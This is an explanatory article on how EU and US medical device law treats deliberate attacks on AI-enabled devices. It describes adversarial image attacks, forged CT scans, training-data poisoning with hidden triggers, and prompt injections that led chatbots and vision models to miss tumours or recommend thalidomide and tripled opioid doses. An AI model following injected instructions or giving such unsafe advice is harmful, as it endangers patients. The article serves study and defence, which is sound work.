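# How medical device regulation treats deliberate attacks on AI-enabled devices

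## How are medical devices approved, and what changes when someone attacks them?

Medical device regulation sets the legal conditions under which manufacturers may sell instruments, machines and programs for diagnosing and treating patients. It covers everything from syringes and scalpels to AI-enabled devices, in which a trained model performs part of the medical function, such as marking a suspected tumour on a scan. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a device or its model fail, misbehave or leak information. Legislators wrote most of the rules to deal with accidents, such as broken parts, user mistakes and programming errors. How well these rules also protect patients from deliberate attacks depends a good deal on how approval works.

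### What makes software a medical device

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), governs medical devices in the European Union. Its definition of a device includes any instrument, apparatus, software or other article that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose in human beings, such as the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease. A device's intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation (its review of the clinical evidence). Two programs with identical code can therefore have different legal status if one company sells its program for detecting irregular heartbeats and the other sells its program for general fitness. General-purpose software is not a device even when a hospital uses it. The software's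 status does not depend on whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. US law also defines a device by its intended use.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of representatives from all EU member states, breaks the definition of a medical device into steps in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). Software that only stores, transmits or archives data, or runs a simple search, is not a medical device. Neither is software that does not act for the benefit of individual patients, such as a program for epidemiological studies. The group explicitly excludes risk of harm as a criterion. A hospital scheduling system is therefore not a medical device, even though its failure could delay an urgent operation and it might be an attractive target for an attacker.

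Three devices illustrate the range. An image-reading aid points out possible disease on X-rays, and a clinician decides what to do. A closed-loop insulin system takes glucose readings, calculates a dose and drives the pump without a person approving each dose. A surgical robot moves instruments inside a patient under teleoperation, meaning a person controls it from a separate console, in the same room or far away.

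The Medical Device Coordination Group treats telesurgery systems as medical devices and remote-control software as software that drives a device, but it says that communication modules are not devices. The link that carries the surgeon's commands can therefore fall outside the definition of a medical device, even though an attacker could reach the patient through it.

Because manufacturers write the statement of purpose, they also have some say in whether the law applies to them. In *The Role of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Regulation*, Ludvigsen (2023) sees considerable uncertainty over whether authorities will classify a product as a medical device when it works as one but its manufacturer does not present it as one. In a later thesis, *Mutual Influences of Cybersecurity and Law*, Ludvigsen (2024) proposes a wider notion of intention to close that gap, and accepts that this may raise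 costs for authorities and manufacturers.

### The routes to market

The EU sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if a decision based on its output could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The class of software that reads X-rays therefore depends on the harm a wrong reading could lead to. A closed-loop insulin system is in class III under a separate rule, because its diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. Where several rules fit, the strictest applies. The Medical Device Coordination Group gives the example of melanoma software that controls a class IIa laser scanner. The software is in class III because it informs a cancer diagnosis.

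The manufacturer then has to show that the device meets the legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment. To do this, it runs a risk management system, evaluates the clinical evidence and compiles technical documentation. For most class I devices, the manufacturer does this alone. No central EU agency approves devices, but those in the higher classes need a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess devices before sale. If the assessment succeeds, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, and the device can move freely within the EU.

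Under the MDR, a hospital that builds a device for its own patients is exempt from most of these obligations if it meets certain conditions. These include that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs at the appropriate level, and that the hospital does not transfer the device to anyone else. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements. A hospital that trains its own image-reading model could qualify for the exemption, and no notified body would then review the model.

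On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to parts of the EU system. The main points include looser classification for certain devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal. It is not yet law, and the Parliament's vote was expected in December 2026, according to a Spanish news report, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

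In the United States a federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews devices itself. The manufacturer sends it a premarket submission, the file that asks for permission to sell, and the type of file depends on how risky and how new the device is:

- In a 510(k), which takes its name from a section of the statute, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, the "predicate".
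- A De Novo request is for a new type of device, of low or moderate risk, that has no predicate. Once the FDA grants it, other manufacturers can use that device as a predicate of their own.
- Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The manufacturer has to show safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself, which usually includes clinical trials.

Strictly speaking, the FDA "approves" only devices in the last group and "clears" those that come through a 510(k), though headlines rarely make this distinction.

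Nearly all AI-enabled devices in the US have reached the market through the 510(k) pathway. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list, of which 1,195 (96%) used that pathway. The earliest dates from 1995. Only ten reached the market in the first ten years, compared with 253 in 2024. By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). A study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that the growth is concentrated in specialties that work with images.

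The typical AI-enabled device in the US analyzes medical images, and its manufacturer obtained clearance by comparing it with an earlier device, called the predicate. This is a fairly sensible test for accidents, because the predicate usually has a record of use. That record is weak evidence about attacks, since an older device may have a clean history only because nobody tried to break into it. Congress has since added separate cybersecurity requirements for devices that can connect to the internet.

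### Law, guidance and standards

Whether a manufacturer was required to defend against a given attack depends partly on what kind of document mentions it. The MDR, the US statute and the FDA's regulations are binding, and authorities can enforce them. In the EU, for instance, authorities can restrict a product's sale or order its recall.

Guidance explains how an authority interprets the law. The Medical Device Coordination Group states that its views are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations. The FDA's main cybersecurity guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), explains that "should" in such documents marks a recommendation. A manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. In practice, the manufacturer must persuade a reviewer who is consulting the guidance, so I would not take "non-binding" to mean "optional".

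A technical standard is a document in which an expert body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out an agreed way of doing something. Standards are voluntary unless a legislator or regulator gives them force. In the EU, a harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, and a device that conforms to it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The MDR had 65 such references in July 2026, after an update covering subjects from surgical implants to washer-disinfectors, according to MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026). The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, so conformity with a standard on implants does not show that a device is protected against hacking. Where standards are missing or insufficient,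 the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which manufacturers must follow unless they can justify a solution that is at least as safe.

In the US, a standard on quality management for medical devices has become law. The FDA incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 into its regulation by reference, and since that rule took effect on 2 February 2026, device makers under the FDA's jurisdiction have had to comply with the standard's text.

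### Accidents and attackers

In engineering, safety means preventing accidents and losses, while security means resisting people who want to cause them. As Ludvigsen writes, "safety applies universally, security requires adversaries". The two overlap, since a security breach can injure a patient just as a broken part can. They can also conflict, because a password that keeps an intruder out of an implanted device also keeps out an emergency physician who does not have it.

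The MDR defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For accidents, engineers can often estimate the probability from test results and past failures. Suppose an insulin pump has two safeguards, a dose limit and an alarm, and each is out of action on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both are out of action on the same day about once in a million days (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). This estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the pump's software, because the attacker can switch off both safeguards at once and choose when to do it.

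Unlike mechanical wear, attackers also adapt to safeguards. If one way into a device is blocked, they look for another, perhaps years after the device passed its assessment. Accuracy tests have a similar limit. If a model reads 98% of a representative set of scans correctly, we can expect about the same accuracy on similar scans, but the result is little guide to how it will perform on scans that someone has altered to make it err. Researchers have built such inputs for medical models in experiments.

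The wording of the MDR fits accidents better than attacks. A device must meet its requirements when people install, maintain and use it properly and in line with its intended purpose, and an attacker does none of this. Ludvigsen argues that the general safety requirements nevertheless oblige manufacturers to make devices that withstand expected attacks, even though the MDR has no provision labelled "cybersecurity". Ludvigsen also writes that states want better security than manufacturers would like to pay for, and that developers have tended towards minimal compliance. The same law governs scalpels and surgical robots, but Ludvigsen points out that robots, pacemakers and insulin pumps lack the many years of incidents and standards that could guarantee a minimum level of safety.

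### Where an attacker can get in

The attack surface of a device is the set of places where an attacker could reach it. For an X-ray reading aid in an ordinary hospital, it might look like this:

| Place | Who usually controls it | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Manufacturer, hospitals that supply images, public collections | Change what the model learns |
| Trained model | Manufacturer or its cloud provider | Alter the model or steal a copy |
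| Third-party software | Outside suppliers | Exploit one flaw in many products |
| Update server | Manufacturer or its cloud provider | Send altered software to every installed device |
| Hospital network | Hospital | Change images in transit or cut the device off |
| Input | Hospital staff and the X-ray machine | Alter the image that the model reads |
| Clinician's screen | Hospital | Change or hide the result |

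The manufacturer controls perhaps half of this. The FDA's term "medical device system" covers the device and the hospital networks, other devices and update servers it connects to, and the agency says manufacturers share responsibility for security with hospitals, healthcare providers and patients. The last row of the table also differs between devices. A radiologist who sees an implausible result on the screen can disregard it, but nobody reviews a closed-loop insulin pump's calculation before it delivers the dose, and a surgical robot's output is the movement of an instrument.

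The main kinds of attack are these:

- Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often invisibly, so that the model gives a wrong output (also called evasion).
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a referral letter, and the model then follows them.
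- In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy.
- In a privacy attack, the answers instead reveal something about the patients whose records trained the model.
- A malicious update delivers the attacker's code through the channel that normally delivers repairs.
- Interception means changing, delaying or replaying messages between two parts of a system, such as a surgeon's console and the robot.
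- Ransomware encrypts files so that the systems that need them stop working, usually until someone pays.

The incidents that the FDA cites as background to its guidance involve conventional software, and none involves an attack on an AI model. WannaCry ransomware affected hospital systems and medical devices worldwide. In 2020, ransomware at a German hospital forced patients to go to another hospital, which delayed their care. The agency also cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in widely used third-party components that raised safety concerns across many types of device.

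Prompt injection is the attack least relevant to authorised devices so far. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist. Clinicians can still paste a referral letter into a general-purpose chatbot. In the EU, a chatbot whose maker states no medical purpose is not a medical device, so the MDR does not require its maker to defend it against instructions hidden in the letter.

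## What have attacks on medical AI been shown to do?

Researchers have attacked medical AI models in experiments since at least 2018, mostly with success. They have made image classifiers give the wrong answer on every test image and have forged tumours that radiologists took for real. It is less clear whether anyone would do this outside a laboratory, because every attack needs some kind of access, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to do harm.

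### How an adversarial example works

An image classifier turns the brightness values of an image's pixels into a score, for instance for how likely it is that a scan shows a tumour. During training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, written θ, to reduce its loss L, which measures how wrong its answers are. The attacker leaves θ alone and changes the image so that the loss goes up. For an image x with the correct answer y, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

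maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. If ε is small enough, people see no difference.

It may seem odd that changes too small to see could alter the answer. Suppose the score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. Let the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs, and let the attacker change each pixel by 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens those with negative weights, so all the tiny effects push the score in the same direction:

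50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 2

If the score is in log-odds, as is common, a shift from −1 to +1 raises the model's estimated probability of a tumour from 27% to 73%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the model's score. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down, most of the effects would cancel. With weights all of size 0.01, the score would typically move by about 0.009. A model that performs well on grainy scans can therefore still fail against an attacker.

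Real neural networks are not weighted sums, so the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to do this:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In the researchers' tests, one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers suggested that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. This explanation is disputed. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The weighted sum illustrates well how small changes add up, but it probably doesn't fully explain the vulnerability.

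A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Computing a gradient requires the model itself, so this is a "white-box" attack. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker doesn't have the model but can train a similar one, attack that, and hope the same images also mislead the target.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tried both kinds of attack on three classifiers they had built, modelled on well-known published systems. The classifiers detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of skin. For the invisible changes, they set ε at 0.02, about five brightness steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also tried a visible patch, which an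 attacker designs once and can put on any image. As a control, they made patches from ordinary images that the model had classified with high confidence.

| Accuracy of the classifier | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
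| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

In the white-box attack with invisible changes, the classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%. The black-box test somewhat favored the attacker, because the substitute model had the same architecture as the target. Finlayson and colleagues consider this setup realistic, since most medical image models start from the same few pretrained networks. Ma and colleagues later found medical images significantly easier to attack than everyday photographs, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025). One explanation they offered is that developers use networks designed for everyday photographs, and these networks may be needlessly large for medical tasks.

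To make invisible changes, an attacker needs digital access to each image before the model processes it. An attacker could stick the patch on the camera lens without any access to the hospital's computers.

Someone who can tamper with an image could instead submit another patient's image that shows the disease. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so software could catch the swap by comparing a new image with the patient's earlier ones. An adversarial example keeps these personal features, so it could pass that check.

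The paper also focuses less on hackers than on doctors or companies with legitimate access and a financial motive. It cites a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required an algorithm to confirm each diagnosis before it paid, such a doctor could alter borderline images, where even an expert reviewer would struggle to prove that anything was wrong. This is a good answer when the motive is fraud, though it depends on insurers using algorithms this way. It is less convincing for an attacker who wants to injure a patient.

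### Forged tumours in CT scans

An adversarial example misleads the model, but a doctor who looks at the same image sees nothing unusual and can still overrule the model. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tried to deceive the doctor as well by changing what the scan shows. They trained two neural networks on public lung scans, one to add tumours and the other to replace them with healthy tissue.

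Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the experiment. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of the scans, removed them from another 30 and left 20 unaltered. The radiologists read the unaltered scans almost perfectly. In their 90 readings of each kind of forgery, they diagnosed cancer in 89 with added tumours and missed it in 81 with removed ones. They agreed that about a third of the fake tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy.

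The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. Mirsky and colleagues also tested an AI model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. Their results table shows that the model detected cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours they had removed, so their description of it as completely fooled is slightly exaggerated.

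Three radiologists is a small sample, but the effect is so large that a bigger one would probably not change the conclusion. An earlier scan or a biopsy could contradict a forged tumour, but Mirsky and colleagues point out that the scare is enough for many purposes, such as getting a political candidate to withdraw.

The attacker needs access to the network that carries scans from the scanner to the radiologist. To see how hard this is, the researchers ran a penetration test, a staged break-in, at a working hospital. They secretly connected a small device to a CT scanner's network link and could then intercept and change scans. They also found that hospitals commonly leave this internal traffic unencrypted.

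Mirsky and colleagues argue that an intruder with that much access would still have reason to use a neural network rather than edit the scans by hand or paste in a picture of a real tumour. Hand editing takes too long if the radiologist reads the scan right away. Many imaging networks have no direct internet connection, so the malware has to work on its own. Each scanner also has its own noise pattern, so tissue copied from another machine would not match.

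A stronger version of the objection is that the intruder could install ransomware instead, as criminals already do, because it does immediate damage and reliably brings in money. But the hospital would notice ransomware at once, whereas staff might act on a forged scan for months. Altered scans can also be used for extortion. Mirsky and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones.

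### Poisoned training text

Data poisoning requires no access to a hospital. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They replaced a small part of it with AI-written medical misinformation and trained their own models on the result. The models were small by commercial standards, with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters according to the paper's supplement. The website of NYU Langone, the hospital group where some of the researchers work, wrongly gives the impression that they poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

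Misinformation in just 0.001% of the training text was enough to make a model produce more harmful medical content. The increase was a modest 4.8%, according to the researchers, whom Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. It came from 2,000 fake articles about vaccines that cost $5 to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, which consist largely of exam questions, so a developer who relied on those scores would have had no warning.

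Commercial models train on far more text, but Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100, as TechSpot reports. This assumes that the attacker has to poison the same proportion of a larger training set. The AI company Anthropic has since found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depends on the size of the model. As few as 250 planted a hidden trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). But that trigger only made the models' output incoherent, and it may take more text to teach a model a false medical claim.

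Many developers also adapt a finished model to a specialty by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned examples during fine-tuning. Size does not seem to offer much protection in either case.

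An attacker can poison web training data just by publishing text where developers will collect it. The attacker can't control which developer picks up the text or which patient sees the result, so this is a bad way to hurt a particular person, but it could slightly mislead many people. Someone who wants to spread vaccine misinformation could also post it for people to read directly, but a false claim looks more credible coming from a medical chatbot than from an anonymous web page, and the chatbot's users can't see its source. A device whose manufacturer trains it on scans from a few known hospitals is presumably much less exposed to this attack.

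### Instructions hidden in images and chats

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single input and cannot reliably tell them apart. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the user types the overriding instruction, from indirect injection, where the instruction is contained in other material given to the model.

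In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models that read both images and text. They asked the models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. Some of these instructions were written inside the image, in letters so small or faint that a person would easily miss them.

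*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 100 clips of surgical and endoscopic video, giving the models eight tasks, such as detecting bleeding or a gauze sponge. The table below shows how often the models made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' figures are for misleading text that stayed on screen for the whole clip.

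| Study and type of error | Model | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues: tumours missed | Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| | GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| | Reka Core | 41% | 92% |
| Zhang and colleagues: wrong answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 50% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 78% |
| | GPT-o4-mini-high | 35% | 76% |
| | Qwen 2.5-VL | 30% | 84% |

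Some of these models were too unreliable for clinical use even without an attack. Clusmann and colleagues deliberately chose tumours that were easy to recognise, and the best model still missed 17% of them. But the attacks made performance much worse. In Zhang and colleagues' study, they caused models both to miss real bleeding and to report bleeding where there was none. Text that appeared for only part of the clip generally had less effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally output a warning that the on-screen text did not match the video.

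Chatbots that give medical advice have the same weakness. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial models, and tampered with half of them. The model made the unsafe recommendation the researchers were aiming for in 102 of the 108 tampered conversations and in four of the other 108. In 75 of the tampered conversations, it kept making the recommendation when the patient asked follow-up questions.

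They then tried to make three of the leading models of the time recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in five out of five attempts and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four out of five. None did so without the attack. Five attempts per model in a single scenario is very little data, and all three companies have since released newer models. Still, the problem was probably not confined to cheap models.

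None of these attacks requires access to the model. Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in the patient's web browser, such as a compromised extension, that adds hidden text to the patient's message. There is a strong case for scepticism about this attack, because code that can change the patient's message can usually change the answer on the screen too, which is easier and works every time. In surgery, the attacker would have to get between the endoscopy equipment and the model. If the surgeon's own video feed is intact, the false answer matters only as far as the surgeon trusts the model over the video.

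A prompt injection can travel inside an ordinary file. Clusmann and colleagues note that hospitals routinely receive images from outside practices, often on an unprotected CD. The sender needs no access to the hospital's network or to anyone's browser. Some chatbots also look up documents before they answer, and an attacker can plant false text in those documents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports an experiment in which five malicious documents per question were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

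### What defences have achieved

Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences: an instruction to behave ethically, a second model that checked the first one's answer, and both together. None of them helped with three of the four models. For the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Asking a model to reason step by step had mixed effects in Zhang and colleagues' tests on bleeding. Accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL but fell from 50% to 37% for GPT-o4-mini-high. In their written reasoning, the models usually first went wrong when describing the scene, such as how the blood was flowing, and their wrong conclusions followed from that description. A reviewer who reads the reasoning may therefore find it coherent.

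Extra training looks more promising. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) presents medical models that read images and text, some of which were given extra training against misleading prompts. Those models consistently did better than the others on adversarial tests and almost exactly as well on standard ones. The benefit carried over to specialties and image types that the extra training did not cover. This is encouraging because Finlayson and colleagues had worried that protecting models against rare attacks would make them misdiagnose more patients in ordinary use. However, the tests used misleading cues and ambiguous questions, and a model that resists those may still fail against pixel changes calculated to fool it.

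Another approach is to check the models' output. Alber and colleagues compared their models' statements with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though their other figures imply that about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. It doesn't require knowing how the attacker got in.

Some of the most useful defences don't involve the model. Encrypting traffic on the hospital network would make it much harder to intercept scans as Mirsky and colleagues did. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a digital fingerprint of every image when it is captured, so that staff can detect later changes. Neither measure would stop an attack that places a patch on the camera lens, because the image would already be wrong when the device recorded it.

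### Attacks in real use

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious attack on an AI model in clinical use. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a hospital could easily mistake a successful one for an ordinary error. In Mirsky and colleagues' blind trial, one of the three radiologists noticed something odd, and only in one scan. The other two noticed nothing.

The closest example to a real case is a test that the security company Mindgard ran on a public medical chatbot from the startup Doctronic. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the testers fed the chatbot fake regulatory updates. It then tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, described methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and said that authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard said such systems were some of the easiest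 targets of his career.

The story attracted attention because Doctronic also runs a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor directly signing off. Mindgard did not test that system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-CEO Matt Pavelle argues that getting a chatbot to write something unsafe does not authorise a prescription. The Utah system can only renew what a patient already takes, from a list of 190 drugs that excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Separate software checks the dose against outside databases, and unusual behaviour is referred to a physician. The manipulation affected only the testers' own session.

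If this description is accurate, it is a good answer to the most alarming of Mindgard's results, and it would hold even if every language model remained easy to trick. But it covers only what the system is allowed to do. A patient who reads a false dose in the public chatbot can act on it without a new prescription, for instance by taking tablets already in the house. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his company could neither prove nor disprove that the pilot runs on a separate version of the chatbot.

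## What does EU device law require against deliberate attack?

Several clauses on risk, software and access in the MDR's safety requirements apply to deliberate attacks as well as accidents, although the requirements don't mention cyberattacks or attacks on trained models. Together, these clauses require manufacturers to provide a fair amount of protection, which is strongest against someone who breaks into a device and weakest against someone who feeds a model a misleading input through its normal channel.

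### The clauses that apply to an attack

Annex I of the MDR lists the general safety and performance requirements. These are the sections that matter most for deliberate attacks, in the version that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2017:

| Section | What the manufacturer must do | What the section leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make the device safe and effective in normal conditions of use, with risks that the benefits justify | Abnormal conditions, such as an attack |
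| 2 | Reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk | Any fixed minimum |
| 3 | Manage risks throughout the device's life, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | A definition of misuse |
| 4 | Reduce risks through safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training | Attackers who adapt to the measures |
| 14.2(d) | Reduce the risks of negative interaction between software and its IT environment | Whether this includes deliberate interference |
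| 17.2 | Develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account information security, verification and validation | Specific security measures |
| 17.4 | Set out the minimum IT security measures needed to run the software as intended | Any duty on the hospital to adopt them |
| 18.8 | Protect the device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could interfere with its functioning | Attacks that need no such access |
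| 23.4(ab) | Put the minimum measures from 17.4 in the instructions for use | Any check that users follow them |

Section 18.8 comes closest to a security requirement. It clearly covers an intruder who gets into an insulin pump and changes the dose. But researchers have demonstrated several attacks that involve no unauthorised access to the device. They have put a patch on a camera lens, added false articles to a model's training data and hidden an instruction in a scan.

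Only the more general sections of Annex I cover attacks like these. Section 17.2 mentions information security without explaining what it includes. Annex I has no rules on where training data should come from or how a model should handle manipulated input. It uses the word "training" several times, but only for training the device's users.

Some of the wording fits accidents much better than attacks. Section 17.1, for example, requires manufacturers to limit the risks from a "single fault condition", meaning that one thing has gone wrong. An attacker can cause several faults at once, so an insulin pump that handles any single fault well could still have no defence against an attack.

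### What the official guidance adds

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), often cited as MDCG 2019-16, gives manufacturers more practical instructions.

A manufacturer of an X-ray reading aid that follows this guidance starts with a threat model, a structured account of who might attack the device, by what route and with what effect. The manufacturer ranks the weaknesses it finds, for instance by their potential to harm patients, and chooses protective measures. The guidance lists 18 kinds, including user authentication, malware protection and checks on the integrity of transmitted data. The manufacturer then tests the device with methods such as penetration testing and fuzz testing (feeding software malformed input to see whether it fails). After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer keeps looking for new weaknesses and supplies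 updates.

The ordinary safety risk assessment should also cover any security weakness or security measure that could harm patients. For example, blanking a screen protects personal data, but MDCG advises against it on a device that displays vital signs.

The guidance strengthens section 17.4 most. On its own, that section might allow a manufacturer to write "use only on a secure network" in the instructions and leave the rest to the hospital. MDCG expects devices to be as autonomous as possible in their security, and manufacturers should not rely on the hospital's measures to make up for vulnerabilities in the device unless they can justify it. The standard is still flexible, because the guidance also lets manufacturers choose less strict controls if a risk assessment supports them.

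An annex gives more than twenty examples of security incidents. In one, an intruder on the hospital network alters images on their way to the archive, which could lead to false diagnoses. This closely resembles the attack on CT scans by Mirsky and colleagues. The annex suggests controlling network access and having the user check the image on the device itself. That check would probably have exposed the forged tumours, since the researchers showed they could intercept scans after the images left the scanner. But a radiologist working elsewhere in the building is unlikely to go to the scanner to check every patient's images.

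The guidance doesn't mention AI, and none of the examples involves a trained model. It uses a definition of information security from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as protection against the theft, deletion or alteration of stored or transmitted data. That definition covers an intruder who tampers with training files on the manufacturer's server, but not someone who publishes false medical articles for developers to collect, even though the effect on the model could be the same.

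The guidance is not binding, but it is very influential in practice. *From Principles to Practice*, a paper that gives feedback on it, calls it the most widely accepted framework in the EU for building cybersecurity into connected medical devices.

The MDCG 2019-16 guidance is also getting old. *A Way Forward for the MDCG 2019-16 Medical Device Security Guidance* (2024), a paper from several EU-funded research projects, identified gaps in it and recommended changes. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-16* (2026) still listed the July 2020 revision as current. That revision predates the wide use of general-purpose chatbots.

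### Does the law cover attacks by implication?

Ludvigsen argues, mainly from sections 17.2 and 17.4, that manufacturers have an implied duty to resist attacks. Software has to be state of the art, which national authorities can interpret to include its security. The device also has to work as intended, and a surgical robot that stops in the middle of an operation does not, whether the cause is a broken part or an attacker. A manufacturer therefore fails to meet the safety requirements if it cannot guarantee that its device will work under attacks it should expect.

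In Ludvigsen's view, EU device law requires at least some encryption, access control and physical security, enough to deter "anything but the most sophisticated adversaries". The article gives Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, as an example of an almost unavoidable attack.

The conclusion seems right, but section 17.4 supports it less well than Ludvigsen suggests. That section only obliges manufacturers to set out requirements, which MDCG interprets as requirements for the hospital's systems, covering measures that the manufacturer could not build into the product. Section 18.8 is a better basis because it concerns the design of the device itself. Its words "as far as possible" mean that the protection need not be perfect, and under section 2 the protection must not harm patients more than it helps them. MDCG's comparison with the EU's separate regulation on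 laboratory tests shows that the latter has no counterpart to section 18.8, so the argument is harder to make for software that analyses blood or tissue samples.

An implied duty also does not specify how much protection is required. Ludvigsen acknowledges that without a mandatory minimum, manufacturers can reduce protection to save money. The scope of the duty can be contentious too. Medtech Insight's *Avoiding MDR Pitfalls On Cybersecurity* discusses an alleged disagreement between a notified body and a manufacturer over which products must demonstrate cybersecurity.

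The manufacturer's stated intention determines whether a product counts as a medical device. It also affects the assessment, because "normal conditions of use" depend on what the manufacturer says the device is for and where it should be used. For example, if the instructions for an X-ray reading aid limit it to images from the hospital's own machines, the manufacturer could argue that it is not responsible for a manipulated image on a CD from an outside practice, even if staff load such CDs every day.

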